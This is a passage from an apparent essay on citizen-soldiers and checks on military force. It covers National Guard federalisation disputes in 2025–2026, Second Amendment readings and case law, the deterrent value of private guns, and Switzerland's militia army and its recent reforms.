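The choice of status also affects whether troops can act as police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the army from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The act covers Guard members under Title 10 but not those under a governor's command. A president who wants soldiers to police a city therefore has good reason to look for a willing governor. Washington, DC, is an exception because it has no governor and the president always commands its Guard.

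### The deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump federalised 2,000 members of the California Guard. The Defense Department added another 2,000 in a memorandum of 9 June, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). AP (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965.

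Trump relied on Section 12406 of Title 10, which lets the president federalise the Guard if there is an invasion, a rebellion or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Governor Gavin Newsom said that none of these conditions applied, that he had not consented, and that the order had bypassed him. Under the statute, such orders shall go through the governor, but the administration had notified the general who runs the California Guard.

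District Judge Charles Breyer ruled for Newsom within days, finding that the protests fell "far short of rebellion" (OPB, 2025). A week later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his ruling because it thought judges should defer heavily to the president. The panel also found that Newsom would have had no veto even with advance notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows Trump to retain control of California National Guard*.

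The administration kept about 300 of the troops in federal service into December, long after Los Angeles had calmed down. It sent some of them to Oregon when a judge there blocked it from federalising Oregon's own Guard, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025). A governor's objection therefore had limited effect if the president could use another state's troops.

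In Illinois, Trump federalised about 300 of the state's Guard members over its governor's objections and brought in about 400 from Texas, whose governor approved, according to IBTimes UK's *Supreme Court Weighs In for First Time on Trump Military Use*. On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to leave a lower court's block on the deployment in place.

The decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces". Both sides had taken the phrase to mean civilian officers such as immigration agents. A legal analysis of the ruling, Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, explains that six justices instead read it as the professional military. On that reading, the president can federalise the Guard only if he is unable to execute the law with the military.

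Five justices added that this test probably applies only where the army could legally execute the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids. The administration said that the president had inherent power to protect federal buildings and staff, and that this did not count as executing the law. The justices replied that, if so, a statute about executing the law could not authorise such protection.

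Under the ruling, a president using this statute has to consider professional soldiers before he can turn to citizen-soldiers. Congress wrote the provision in 1908, when many people regarded the state militias as undisciplined and likely to cause bloodshed, and the regular army as more reliable and less partisan. Trenchard and the Anti-Federalists believed nearly the opposite.

The administration told the Court that the Guard was better suited to Chicago because of its members' "ties to the community". It was justifying a deployment with the same ties that defenders of militias usually cite as a reason why a ruler can't misuse citizen-soldiers. The argument did not fit the Texans well, since they came from another state.

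Trump then announced that he would withdraw the federalised troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The Justice Department tried to drop its appeal in the California case, but the Ninth Circuit refused (Moore, 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*). On 23 October 2026 a divided panel ruled against the president, holding that his claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles was not even "a colorable assessment" (quoted in California Governor's Office, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*). The decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). It matters because it means judges can review a president's claim of rebellion and owe it only limited deference.

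These were defeats for the president, but they did not restore the governors' old power. The governors won because Trump had not met conditions set by Congress, and Congress could loosen those conditions. The Illinois decision was also a preliminary ruling about one statute. It did not decide when a president may use the Insurrection Act, a separate set of laws that lets him deploy either the army or a federalised Guard at home. In California, the troops had stayed on the streets for more than six months despite the governor's objection.

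Governors have more say over the deployment in Washington, DC, which began in August 2025 and is still going on. Trump commands the city's own Guard, but the troops from elsewhere came because their governors agreed to send them. The force reached about 5,000 in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). Most of the governors who took part were Republicans, although several Democrats sent troops in June for the celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary, as Lonsdorf (2026) reported in *In a first since Trump deployed the guard to D.C.*

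District Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that the Washington deployment was illegal. An appeals court suspended the ruling the next month, partly because the president may have a "unique power" in the capital. The court heard arguments in October 2026. The administration has extended the mission to January 2029.

On 7 December, 12 of the 13 members of Washington, DC's council asked six newly elected Democratic governors to bring their states' troops home, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *DC lawmakers call on new Democratic governors to withdraw US National Guard* (2026). Those states had about 650 troops in the city, 493 of them from Georgia. The new governors can withdraw them without going to court, but they can't stop other states from sending more.

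### What federal control gained and lost

Federal money and standards made the Guard a far better army than the militia had been. By 1986 the Army National Guard provided 46 per cent of the army's combat units. Such a large force would have been of little use to the country if its members could refuse to cross the border, as New York militiamen did in 1812, or if each governor could decide which wars to join.

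Federal control has also protected people from their own state governments. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower federalised the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, and sent in paratroopers from the regular army. Guardsmen who had kept the students out now had orders to protect them. President Lyndon Johnson federalised the Alabama Guard in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers when Governor George Wallace would not.

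Supporters of the Los Angeles deployment cited these cases. Hot Air's *Newsom Loses Bigly To Trump In the Ninth On Nat'l Guard* (2025) pointed out that neither Arkansas nor Alabama was in total rebellion when presidents stepped in. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a president may never override a governor. But Eisenhower acted under the Insurrection Act to enforce a federal court order that a governor had defied, so Little Rock is weak evidence that Trump met the conditions of Section 12406. State command doesn't guarantee restraint either. The Ohio Guard was under the governor's orders when it killed four students at Kent State University in 1970.

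The clearest loss from centralisation is that a governor can no longer keep troops out of a foreign mission he thinks is wrong. The force also shrank, mostly because of the earlier neglect. The Guard has roughly 430,000 members, fewer than the militia Madison counted on, in a country with more than a hundred times as many people. It is too small to play the role he gave the militia, even if governors commanded all of it.

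Federal law still lets a state keep a separate defence force that the president cannot draft into the army. About twenty states have one. Most are small and lightly armed because their states have to pay for them.

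## Does the Second Amendment preserve a citizen check on force?

The Second Amendment, in force since 1791, protects Americans' right to own guns, but it does little to preserve a citizen force that could check a government. Under current case law, most adults may keep a handgun at home and carry one in public. They have no constitutional right to form a military company, and the Supreme Court has suggested that legislatures may ban the weapons most useful to an army.

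The amendment is one sentence in two parts. The first calls "a well regulated Militia" necessary to the security of a free state, and the second forbids infringing "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". Lawyers and historians disagree about how far the first part limits the second.

### Three readings of one sentence

For most of the twentieth century, judges read the amendment as barring the federal government from interfering with state militias. Justice John Paul Stevens defended this view in his 2008 dissent in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (reprinted by Teaching American History). He thought the right covered only weapons connected with service in a state-organised militia, and that its ultimate purpose was to protect the states' share of power. Linguists have since searched large databases of founding-era writing and found that "bear arms" usually had a military meaning,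 which supports his view.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in District of Columbia v. Heller, had a good reply to the view that the right exists only within an organised militia. Congress has the power to organise the militia and decide who belongs to it, so it could end such a right by leaving people out. The later history of the National Guard strengthens his point. The president can take control of the Guard, so a right to serve in it gives citizens little protection against a president.

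Scalia read the amendment as protecting an individual right. He noted that the Constitution uses "the right of the people" elsewhere for rights that each person holds, while the militia included only able-bodied men of certain ages. He said the founders wrote the right into the Constitution because they feared that the new government would destroy the militia by disarming its members, but most Americans valued it even more for self-defence and hunting. Hardy (2020), in *The Janus-Faced Second Amendment*, argues that the amendment has two clauses because it had to satisfy two groups, one that valued the militia as an institution and another that feared being disarmed.

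A right centred on self-defence protects weapons suited to stopping a burglar, which may be of little use against an army. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet asked what would play the musket's anti-tyranny role today, and was not sure that handguns would.

Sanford Levinson, a liberal law professor, took the amendment's anti-tyranny purpose seriously when few of his colleagues did. Levinson (1989), in *The Embarrassing Second Amendment*, suggested that they ignored the amendment because they might dislike what they found in it. He found real support for the idea that an armed population was supposed to restrain the government, much as elections and divided powers do. *The Second Amendment*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes his essay as the breakthrough for scholars who favoured an individual right.

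But the same Constitution defines making war on the United States as treason and lets Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections, so it can hardly also let each gun owner decide when to revolt. This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of Levinson's argument, that guns might make a would-be tyrant more cautious even if nobody has a legal right to use them against him.

The historian Saul Cornell argues that the amendment created a "civic right", which let citizens keep the weapons they needed to meet their legal duty to serve in the militia (quoted from his book in History News Network's *Saul Cornell*). He rejects both of the usual readings. Commonplace's *Finally a New Paradigm*, a review of the same book, compares this duty to a tax, because most colonies made men own and maintain a military-quality gun. Under Cornell's reading, a government could regulate guns quite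 heavily without violating the right, for instance by inspecting them at musters.

In an exchange with Cornell, Tushnet asked whether this was really a separate reading. If the right doesn't depend on belonging to a state-organised militia, he suggested, it starts to look like an individual right again. And if citizens have a duty to keep order when the government fails to, they might need guns to protect themselves and their neighbours. Cornell could avoid this by tying the right closely to militia service, but so few people now have that duty that the right would protect almost nobody.

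Williams (1991), in *Civic Republicanism and the Citizen Militia*, accepted something close to that conclusion. Republican writers in the tradition of Machiavelli and Harrington trusted an armed people because they imagined a militia that included all citizens and trained them to put the common good first. Today's gun owners are only part of the public and have no such training. In a later book, *The mythic meanings of the Second Amendment*, Williams held that the amendment gives individuals a right to arms only as members of a united people, whose uprising would be a revolution rather than a civil war.

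A united people is a demanding condition, and Americans did not meet it even in 1776, when perhaps a fifth of white colonists stayed loyal to the king. The militia of 1791 also left out women and most Black people. If the right requires a united people, it arguably never applied, which is odd for a clause the founders meant to have some effect.

### What the courts decided

In December 1879, Herman Presser led about 400 armed men through Chicago. They belonged to a society of mostly German socialist workers who wanted to be able to defend themselves against the police and company guards. Illinois had just banned private groups from drilling or parading with arms without the governor's licence, and a court fined Presser $10. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). It held that the Second Amendment limited only the federal government, and that states could forbid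 private military companies. It added that a state could not disarm its people so completely that the United States lost its militia.

*United States v. Miller* (1939) concerned two men who had taken an unregistered sawn-off shotgun across a state line. The Court heard only the government's side, because nobody appeared for the defendants. It upheld the charge because it had seen no evidence that such a gun had a reasonable relationship to a well-regulated militia. Lower courts took this as support for the state-militia reading. Levinson pointed out that the test could instead protect military weapons, since rocket launchers are much more useful to a modern militia than hunting rifles.

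The Court avoided that result in *Heller*, when it struck down Washington, DC's ban on handguns in the home by 5 votes to 4. Scalia took from *Miller* the rule that the amendment protects weapons "in common use at the time", and he treated self-defence as the core of the right. He admitted that the right, read this way, no longer fully matched its stated purpose. Militiamen in 1791 brought lawful weapons from home that were adequate for war. An equally effective militia today might need weapons that are highly unusual among civilians, and he conceded that small arms, however many people had them, might be useless against today's tanks and bombers. He still concluded that modern developments could not change the meaning of the right.

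This is a defensible way to read a legal text. But it gives up the main point for anyone who values the amendment as a check on force, because the law protects a weapon based on its popularity with civilians, regardless of whether it would be useful against soldiers.

The later cases have mostly concerned who may have a gun and where. *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010) applied the amendment to the states, which overturned part of *Presser* but left its rule on private military companies in place. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court struck down a New York law that required people to show a special need before they could carry a concealed handgun. It also told judges to uphold a gun law only if it fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) relaxed this test a little. The Court let Congress disarm people who are under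 domestic-violence restraining orders, and said a modern law must match the principles behind old laws but doesn't need to be identical to one. In June 2026, the Court ruled against the federal prosecution of a cannabis user for having a gun (Rockefeller Institute, *Guns, Ganja, and Gavels*, 2026).

The Supreme Court came closer to the question of military usefulness on 2 December 2026, when it heard challenges to bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, on the AR-15, a civilian relative of the army's M-16. Unlike the M-16, which can fire automatically, the AR-15 fires once for each pull of the trigger. The question in *Grant v. Higgins* (2026), the Connecticut case, is whether Americans have a right to own semiautomatic rifles that are in common use for lawful purposes.

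The justices seemed closely divided over the constitutionality of AR-15 bans, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026). In *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, Ford (2026) thought the Court was generally sceptical of the bans, although Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not seem ready to accept the challengers' arguments. Roberts said the common-use test "doesn't seem to make much sense", according to Cruise (2026) in *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*. Justice Elena Kagan objected that, under that test, a weapon's protection would depend on how quickly governments acted. For example, machine guns are rare among civilians partly because Congress banned civilian sales of new ones in 1986.

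Some gun owners still openly cite resistance to tyranny as a reason for gun rights. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of G. Antaeus B. Edelsohn in Support of Petitioners*, Edelsohn (2026) told the Supreme Court that the amendment's military purpose covers the AR-15. According to Bloomberg Law's *Oral Argument on AR-15 Ban Centers on Self-Defense, Hunting* (2026), a Massachusetts gun-shop owner told a federal appeals court in March that the founders would have valued firepower for resisting a tyrannical government. But the question before the Supreme Court is about common use, and the justices could strike down both bans without endorsing armed resistance.

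### A militia that may not drill

A government could call up the unorganised militia, the men whom federal law enrols automatically at 17, but it would then choose their officers and give them orders. Without a call-up, they have no legal way to form a military unit.

Every state restricts private military activity in some way. About thirty have laws like the one used to convict Presser, and about half ban weapons training for people who intend to use it in a civil disorder. Prosecutors seldom use these laws, so private groups that call themselves militias exist. Their members may belong to the unorganised militia, but that gives them no authority to act as one.

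States have good reasons for such laws. In the early 1980s, a paramilitary arm of the Ku Klux Klan trained in Texas while Klansmen threatened Vietnamese fishermen on Galveston Bay. In 1982 a federal judge used Texas's law on private armies to stop the training. But these laws also bar peaceful citizens from preparing as a group to resist a tyrant. They may own rifles, but they lack the state leadership that Madison's plan relied on.

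### Do private guns deter a modern state?

Armed Americans outnumber the military by more than Madison imagined. About a third of adults say they own a gun, which is roughly 85 million people, while the active-duty forces have about 1.3 million. That is about 65 to one, more than three times the highest ratio he estimated, although modern weapons make headcount a poor guide to how a battle would go.

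Levinson thought dismissing small arms for this reason was a mistake. He cited Northern Ireland and the Israeli-occupied territories, where advanced weapons had not ended resistance. He argued that a government facing an entirely disarmed population can suppress protest more easily than one that has to expect some of its soldiers and officials to die.

The number of people needed to occupy the country supports his argument. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies gave a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. At that ratio, occupying a country of about 340 million would take 6.8 million people, but the US has fewer than 3 million active troops, reservists and police combined. There is little evidence for the rule, and a ruler would not need to occupy places that supported him. Even so, a government that much of the country actively resisted would probably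 run out of soldiers and police long before weapons.

Levinson's examples also show how limited the effect can be. British soldiers operated in Northern Ireland for 38 years, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) never forced them out. Israel has held the West Bank since 1967. The IRA relied heavily on weapons smuggled from the United States and Libya, so its campaign is weak evidence for the value of guns that people already own legally. Widespread gun ownership could still save time at the start of a crisis, which matters if a small army can win by moving before the public organises, as Trenchard feared.

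Iraq is a harder case for the deterrence argument. Private guns were common there under Saddam Hussein, yet he held the presidency for 24 years, until a foreign invasion removed him. The occupiers then faced a serious insurgency, armed largely from looted army depots. The main change was that the old state's informers, police and army were gone. While they were watching, Iraqis could not safely organise, even though many owned guns.

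Shooting at soldiers may also weaken the other restraint on a ruler, which is the soldiers' willingness to refuse orders. A conscript facing an unarmed crowd can stand still and harm nobody, but if the crowd shoots at him, he has to protect himself and his friends, and his officers have some justification for calling the crowd an enemy.

### Whose side would gun owners take?

The deterrence argument usually depends on armed citizens opposing the government, but they might support it or fight each other. In surveys, Republicans are about twice as likely as Democrats to say they own a gun, so a president whom gun owners liked would have less to fear from them than one they disliked, regardless of whether either was violating the constitution.

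The best American example of private force used for good government is from Athens, Tennessee, where in 1946 returning veterans besieged the jail to which a corrupt sheriff's men had taken the ballot boxes, and forced an honest count. The veterans were fighting county deputies rather than an army, and they took many of their rifles from a local armoury. In the 1960s, armed Black residents in Louisiana and Mississippi protected civil rights workers when local police would not.

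But in Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white men overthrew an elected biracial city government and killed an unknown number of Black residents, probably dozens. Local militia units joined the attackers, and neither the governor nor the president reversed the coup.

Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the leader of the Oath Keepers, a private armed group, urged President Trump to invoke the Insurrection Act and call up the militia, meaning men like his own. His followers stored rifles at a hotel across the river from Washington. These armed citizens claimed the militia's authority while trying to keep a defeated president in office.

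Williams (1996), in *The Militia Movement and Second Amendment Revolution*, examined the private militias of the 1990s, which claimed to act for "the people" but represented a small and unusual part of them. A publication from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, predicts that militia groups will align more closely with white supremacists as the country becomes more diverse. That prediction need not apply to gun owners in general, most of whom belong to no such group. But private gun ownership, unlike a universal militia, does not ensure that armed citizens resemble the public as a whole.

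### Armed drones and robots

Little law addresses whether the amendment protects armed drones or robots, and no court appears to have held that it does. Terzian argues in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* that robotic weapons are not yet "arms" in the constitutional sense but could become so. He disputes the view that the amendment covers only weapons a person can carry by hand. Weaver's law journal column *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2022) discusses how courts should treat AI-enabled weapons.

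Litigants have been cautious about invoking the Second Amendment. In 2015 Austin Haughwout, a Connecticut teenager, posted a video of a drone firing a handgun, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigated. According to GunsAmerica, a firearms website, his lawyer said that invoking the amendment in their brief would be "too cute".

Gun-rights advocates have a stronger case for weapons that people would use against robots. AmmoLand's *Where's My EMP Rifle?* (2025) argues that the amendment already covers a shoulder-fired device that disables electronics, since a person could carry it and use it in self-defence. The Supreme Court said in a 2016 case about stun guns that the amendment can protect weapons that did not exist in 1791.

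Armed drones are unlikely to become common enough to pass the common-use test, because few people can lawfully fly one. Since 2018, federal law has forbidden people to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without official permission, with a fine of up to $25,000 per violation. By contrast, millions of Americans had bought AR-15s before the Court considered whether states could ban them.

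## How does the Swiss militia army keep force in citizens' hands?

Along with a rifle, Switzerland gives its citizens a unit, officers and regular training, which American gun owners lack. Nearly all its soldiers and most of their officers have civilian jobs, so the government has no large professional force to use instead of them. Even so, Swiss citizen-soldiers have shot strikers and demonstrators when ordered to, and voters have limited the government more visibly than soldiers have.

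### From cantonal troops to a federal militia

Machiavelli thought the Swiss had revived the Roman union of citizen and soldier, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Switzerland’s ‘militia’ system*. In 1772 the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommended their system to the Poles, writing that every citizen should be a soldier by duty and none by profession. But the Swiss were also Europe's best-known mercenaries. Their regiments served foreign kings for centuries, and Switzerland banned recruitment for such service only in 1859.

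The modern Swiss state dates from 1848, a year after a short civil war between its member states, the cantons. The 1848 constitution made every Swiss man liable for military service and barred the federal government from keeping a standing army. A canton needed federal permission to keep more than 300 permanent troops, not counting its police.

The ban protected the cantons at least as much as individual citizens. The cantons raised and trained most of the federal army, so the central government depended on them for soldiers, much as Madison wanted the American federal government to depend on the states.

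The cantons lost much of this power in 1874, when a new constitution kept the ban on a federal standing army but put the Confederation in charge of training and weapons. The cantons kept their infantry units and appointed the officers, and in 1895 voters refused to transfer the cantons' remaining military powers to the Confederation. A canton could still use its own units to keep order if its police could not cope. Voters chose in 2004 to remove that power as part of a large reform of federal finances, and since 2008 only the Confederation has been able to deploy the army.

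The American states lost control of their militias in a similar way, but the cantons kept more of the everyday means of force. Nearly all Swiss police officers work for a canton or a city, and in 1978 voters rejected a plan for a federal security police.

Article 58 of the Swiss constitution, which makes the army a militia "in principle", dates only from 1999. It is looser than the old ban on standing troops and allows professional pilots, instructors and special forces. It also sets no minimum number of soldiers, so a Swiss government could cut the army to a fraction of its present size and still comply.

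### One recruit's ten years

Swiss men who turn 18 in 2026 have to report for selection from this year, according to *Rekrutierungszentren der Armee*, a report by the defence ministry's (VBS) auditors. They attend an information day and later spend up to three days at a recruitment centre, where staff test their health, fitness and aptitude. About 70 per cent of men who go through selection are fit for military service (Campell, 2026, *Armee verliert jährlich 12'000 Soldaten*).

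According to the ministry's *Bericht zur Weiterentwicklung des Dienstpflichtsystems* (VBS, 2025), a fit man does military service unless he has a conflict of conscience, in which case he does civilian service for one and a half times as long. A man fit only for lighter duty joins civil protection, which mostly deals with disasters. A man fit for neither pays the exemption tax, unless he has a serious disability.

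A conscript who is fit and willing to serve goes to recruit school, usually for 18 weeks, and then returns to his job or studies. Over the following years he attends six refresher courses of about three weeks each. He serves 245 days in all, and the army discharges him after ten years, typically at around age 30. Sergeants and officers stay longer.

A conscript can also do all his service in one stretch. A private who does this remains liable for duty until the end of the seventh year after he becomes a soldier, according to a cantonal notice, *Entlassung aus der Militärdienstpflicht 2026*.

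This pattern of service gives soldiers some of what they need to refuse orders together. The men of a company meet regularly and know one another, and they don't depend on the army for their living. But they spend about 49 weeks of the year apart, and while serving they are under military law, so a man who disobeys risks prosecution even if he has no military career to lose.

### Part-time officers, rifles at home and a general for emergencies

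Militia officers start in the same recruit schools as everyone else. The army trains promising recruits as sergeants, then trains some of those sergeants as lieutenants. It can compel a suitable man to accept promotion. An officer who commands a company for a few weeks may be an engineer or a lawyer for the rest of the year. The Bundesrat (2026), Switzerland's seven-member government, kept this system in its latest defence guidelines, under which part-time officers and sergeants train the recruits, while professionals prepare and support them.

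Trenchard and Smith both wanted officers with a stake in the constitution, and Switzerland had many. For much of the twentieth century, senior bankers and company managers were often senior militia officers too. They had little reason to help a general overthrow the state, but they were hardly neutral in conflicts between employers and workers.

Between training courses, a soldier normally keeps his rifle at home and must practise with it at a range. Until 2007 the army also gave him a sealed tin of 50 cartridges, so that he could fight his way to his unit if war broke out. It took the ammunition back after a public argument about suicides and family killings. The rifle would now be of limited use in a sudden crisis unless its owner had bought cartridges himself.

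The army has no general in peacetime. Parliament elects one as commander-in-chief only when the country calls up large numbers of troops for its defence, and only four men have held the post since 1847. The Bundesrat's guidelines keep this rule.

Electing the general does not guarantee a safe choice. Parliament elected Ulrich Wille in 1914, and a year later he privately advised the government that it was a good moment to enter the war on Germany's side. The government ignored him, and Switzerland stayed neutral.

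In an emergency, the government can mobilise troops before parliament meets. Under Article 185 of the constitution, it must summon parliament at once if it mobilises more than 4,000 soldiers for active service or expects to need them for more than three weeks. This rule is an obstacle to a long military takeover, but the government could still use a few hundred soldiers against a crowd for one night without summoning parliament.

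### The strike of 1918 and the Geneva shooting of 1932

In early November 1918, Wille, who feared a revolution, persuaded the government to send troops into Zurich. Labour leaders responded by calling a national strike, and about 250,000 people stopped work between 12 and 14 November. The leaders wanted a 48-hour week, votes for women and old-age insurance. They also wanted the army to become a "people's army", although it already conscripted men from every class.

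The government called up about 95,000 soldiers. Commanders sent largely rural units into Zurich because they doubted that men from working-class districts would act against strikers. The strike committee gave in after three days because it expected the army to crush the strike if it went on. On the last afternoon, soldiers from French-speaking Switzerland shot three men dead in Grenchen, a German-speaking watchmaking town.

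In 1918 the government depended on citizens in general rather than on any particular group of them. Farmers' sons had little sympathy for urban socialists, and many had spent months on guard duty away from their farms. An army drawn from the whole public contains all the public's divisions, so a government that can choose which units to call up can use one part of the country against another.

On 9 November 1932, a far-right party in Geneva held a mock trial of two socialist leaders, and the left organised a counter-demonstration. The canton's government doubted that its police could cope and asked for soldiers. The defence ministry sent about 600 recruits from the barracks in Lausanne, who had been in uniform for about six weeks. When a small detachment moved through the crowd, demonstrators jostled the soldiers and seized or broke some of their rifles. The detachment drew back, and an officer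 ordered it to fire. The soldiers killed 13 people and wounded about 65.

These recruits expected to be civilians again within months, which is supposed to make a soldier hold his fire. But they were also inexperienced and frightened, had only just begun to learn to obey, and didn't know one another as well as soldiers who have attended years of refresher courses in the same company. Geneva is therefore a poor test of how a mature militia unit would behave, though it is good evidence that a government that can choose its soldiers can find some who will shoot, even in a citizen army.

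A federal court later sent Léon Nicole, one of the socialist leaders, to prison for six months for his part in the unrest. A year after the shooting, the canton's voters elected its first government with a socialist majority, led by Nicole. Swiss soldiers have not fired on demonstrators since the shooting, but governments have seldom sent them to face any.

### What citizens have voted on

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures, or on a change to the constitution by collecting 100,000. They have used these rights on military questions many times, and some of the main votes since 1978 are these:

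| Year | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Create a federal security police | 56% no |
| 1989 | Abolish the army | 64% no |
| 1992 | Allow civilian service | 83% yes |
| 2011 | Keep army rifles in armouries, with other gun rules | 56% no |
| 2013 | End conscription | 73% no |
| 2014 | Fund Gripen fighter jets | 53% no |
| 2020 | Buy new fighter jets | 50.1% yes |
| 2025 | Introduce a citizen service for men and women | 84% no |
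| 2026 | Restrict civilian service | 52.5% yes |

The 1989 result alarmed the army's supporters because more than a third of voters had wanted no army. With the Cold War ending as well, the government began to shrink the force. It had around 600,000 members in 1989 and about 200,000 by 2004, and its target from 2018 was 100,000. Voters approved the 2004 reduction by a large majority.

Switzerland kept conscription and even wrote the militia principle into its constitution, but it cut its militia by more than four-fifths after the Cold War. A weaker foreign threat would have been no reason for that cut if the Swiss had wanted a large militia mainly to restrain their own government. In practice, even the country most attached to the citizen-soldier has set the size of its army according to the foreign threat.

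The fighter jet votes gave citizens a say over a kind of force that soldiers can do little to limit by refusing orders, since a squadron needs few pilots. In 2014, voters refused to fund the Gripen, which stopped the government from buying the jets.

The citizen service initiative would have required all young citizens, women as well as men, to serve in the army, in civil protection or in other community service. Parliament rejected it in June 2025 without offering an alternative. The campaigners replied in Service Citoyen's *Parlament verpasst historische Chance* (2025) that the people now had to save the militia system. Opponents objected to the cost and to making women serve when they already do most of the unpaid work at home. The initiative lost in every canton in the vote of 30 November 2025.

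On 14 June 2026, citizens voted to tighten military duty for the men who already owe it by restricting the civilian-service alternative. Until 2009, a man who wanted to do civilian service had to persuade a panel that his objection was sincere, according to Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian-service alternative for young men* (2026). Since then, he has only had to serve one and a half times as long as he still owed the army. Ministers complained that soldiers were switching to civilian service late in their army service for convenience.

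The new law sets a minimum of 150 days of civilian service and should take effect in mid-2027. A soldier with 20 days of military service left would now do 30 days of civilian service, but under the new law he will have to do 150. The minimum changes nothing for a man with 100 or more days left. Voters on the left and in the cities mostly opposed the law as unfair to conscientious objectors.

Civilian service protects a man's conscience by letting him leave the army, but it also removes some of the people most likely to refuse a bad order. The new law may keep some of them in, but probably not many if the government is right that most of those who leave late do so for convenience.

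### Over the limit and short of soldiers

The Swiss army exceeds its legal size limit but doesn't have enough people for its refresher courses. It had about 147,000 members in March 2024, 5 per cent above the limit of 140,000, according to Swissinfo's *Number of Swiss armed forces exceeds specified limit*. But some 42,800 of them had finished their training duty and no longer had to attend refresher courses. Swissinfo reported that, according to the 2025 army census, early departures were leaving posts in those courses empty.

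The army had 147,017 members at the latest census, in October 2026. It needs at least 100,000 it can use, and VBS estimates that this requires about 140,000 enrolled, because some people cannot leave essential civilian jobs in an emergency. Campell reports that the army loses almost 12,000 of the roughly 26,000 people liable for service each year, mainly through early moves to civilian service. A record 7,211 men were admitted to civilian service in 2025, according to VMG, an association of military societies, in *Neuer Negativ-Rekord mit 7‘211 Zivi-Zulassungen 2025* (2026).

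The ministry expects the army's total membership to fall below 130,000 by 2030, when the last two age groups that owed twelve years of service rather than ten will have left. At the ministry's ratio, the army could use about 93,000 of 130,000 members.

The government backed a compulsory security service in June 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss government backs compulsory civil protection service* (2026) reported. In the version the defence ministry (VBS) worked out in 2025, civilian service and civil protection would merge into a new disaster protection organisation. Its members would serve 245 days over ten years, the same as soldiers, and those who joined for reasons of conscience would serve 285 on average. The army would gain recruits only if fewer men chose to leave it, which the ministry could not promise. The ministry thinks the plan requires amending two articles of the constitution, and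 any such amendment needs a national vote.

VBS also studied a system that would require women to report for selection but would take only as many people as the army and civil protection needed. This would widen the choice of recruits and treat the sexes equally, but most people would not serve. For now the government wants only a compulsory information day for women. It sent the proposal to parliament in September 2026, and Campell expects a popular vote in 2028.

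### A militia battalion for drones

On 19 June 2026 the defence minister, Martin Pfister, presented the new defence guidelines as the start of a "transformation" of the army, according to Moneycab's *Der Bundesrat will die Armee "in aller Konsequenz" auf neue Bedrohungen ausrichten* (2026). The government considers sabotage, cyberattacks and long-range strikes more likely than an invasion. It has not decided how to pay for the changes.

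In *Leitlinien des Bundesrats für die Verteidigung*, the Bundesrat calls the militia a fundamental advantage because it anchors the army in society, makes it easier to work with civilian authorities, allows rapid mobilisation and brings in civilian skills. The Bundesrat does not list limiting the government as a reason. That is unsurprising in a government document, but it means that the official case for the militia would weaken if machines did the military work better.

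The Bundesrat expects drones and robots to support soldiers in some of their tasks and to take over others. It concludes that more soldiers must learn to operate these machines, and keeps the requirement for at least 100,000 people. A first drone battalion, made up of militia soldiers, is due in 2028. It will scout, attack targets and use drones to intercept other drones. The army will not replace its tanks and other heavy weapons one for one.

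A militia could be quite good at drone warfare, since a part-time soldier may write software or repair electronics for a living. Putting the drones in a militia unit also keeps them under citizens' control, at least at first. But neither the guidelines nor Article 58 sets how many citizens must control them. If one operator could eventually direct dozens of machines, a single battalion might do work that once took thousands of soldiers and still count as a militia. Switzerland has no minimum crew rule to address this gap.

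Some tasks are already moving away from the ordinary militia because they require a fast response. Under the guidelines, professional units, soldiers doing their service in one stretch, specialised units and any troops on a refresher course must be ready within hours. Militia units kept at high readiness follow within 24 to 96 hours, and the rest come later if needed. The troops ready within hours are the kind of small, fast force that Trenchard feared, although they exist because of the threat from an invader's missiles.

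The guidelines also give three new regional divisions command over every kind of operation on the ground, from helping the police to fighting an invader. This avoids a confusing change of command in a crisis. It also means the same headquarters would run both a war and a deployment among Swiss civilians.

Equipment is a more immediate limit than manpower, since the army can fully equip only 4 of its 17 infantry battalions. Helfenberger (2026) reports in *Aufbau oder Kompensation?* that rearmament will need up to 700 more full-time posts. That is a small number compared with 147,000 militia members, but complicated weapons tend to need permanent staff, and a militia depends on those staff if it cannot run its equipment itself.

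### Neutrality, direct democracy and size

Because Switzerland is neutral, its militia has not faced the demand for troops abroad that helped turn the American militia into a federal reserve. The country has fought no foreign war since 1815, so part-time soldiers who stay near home have suited it well. This is changing slightly, since the government now wants to hold some compulsory refresher courses abroad, according to *Obligatorische WKs im Ausland und Infotage für Frauen* (Frank, 2026).

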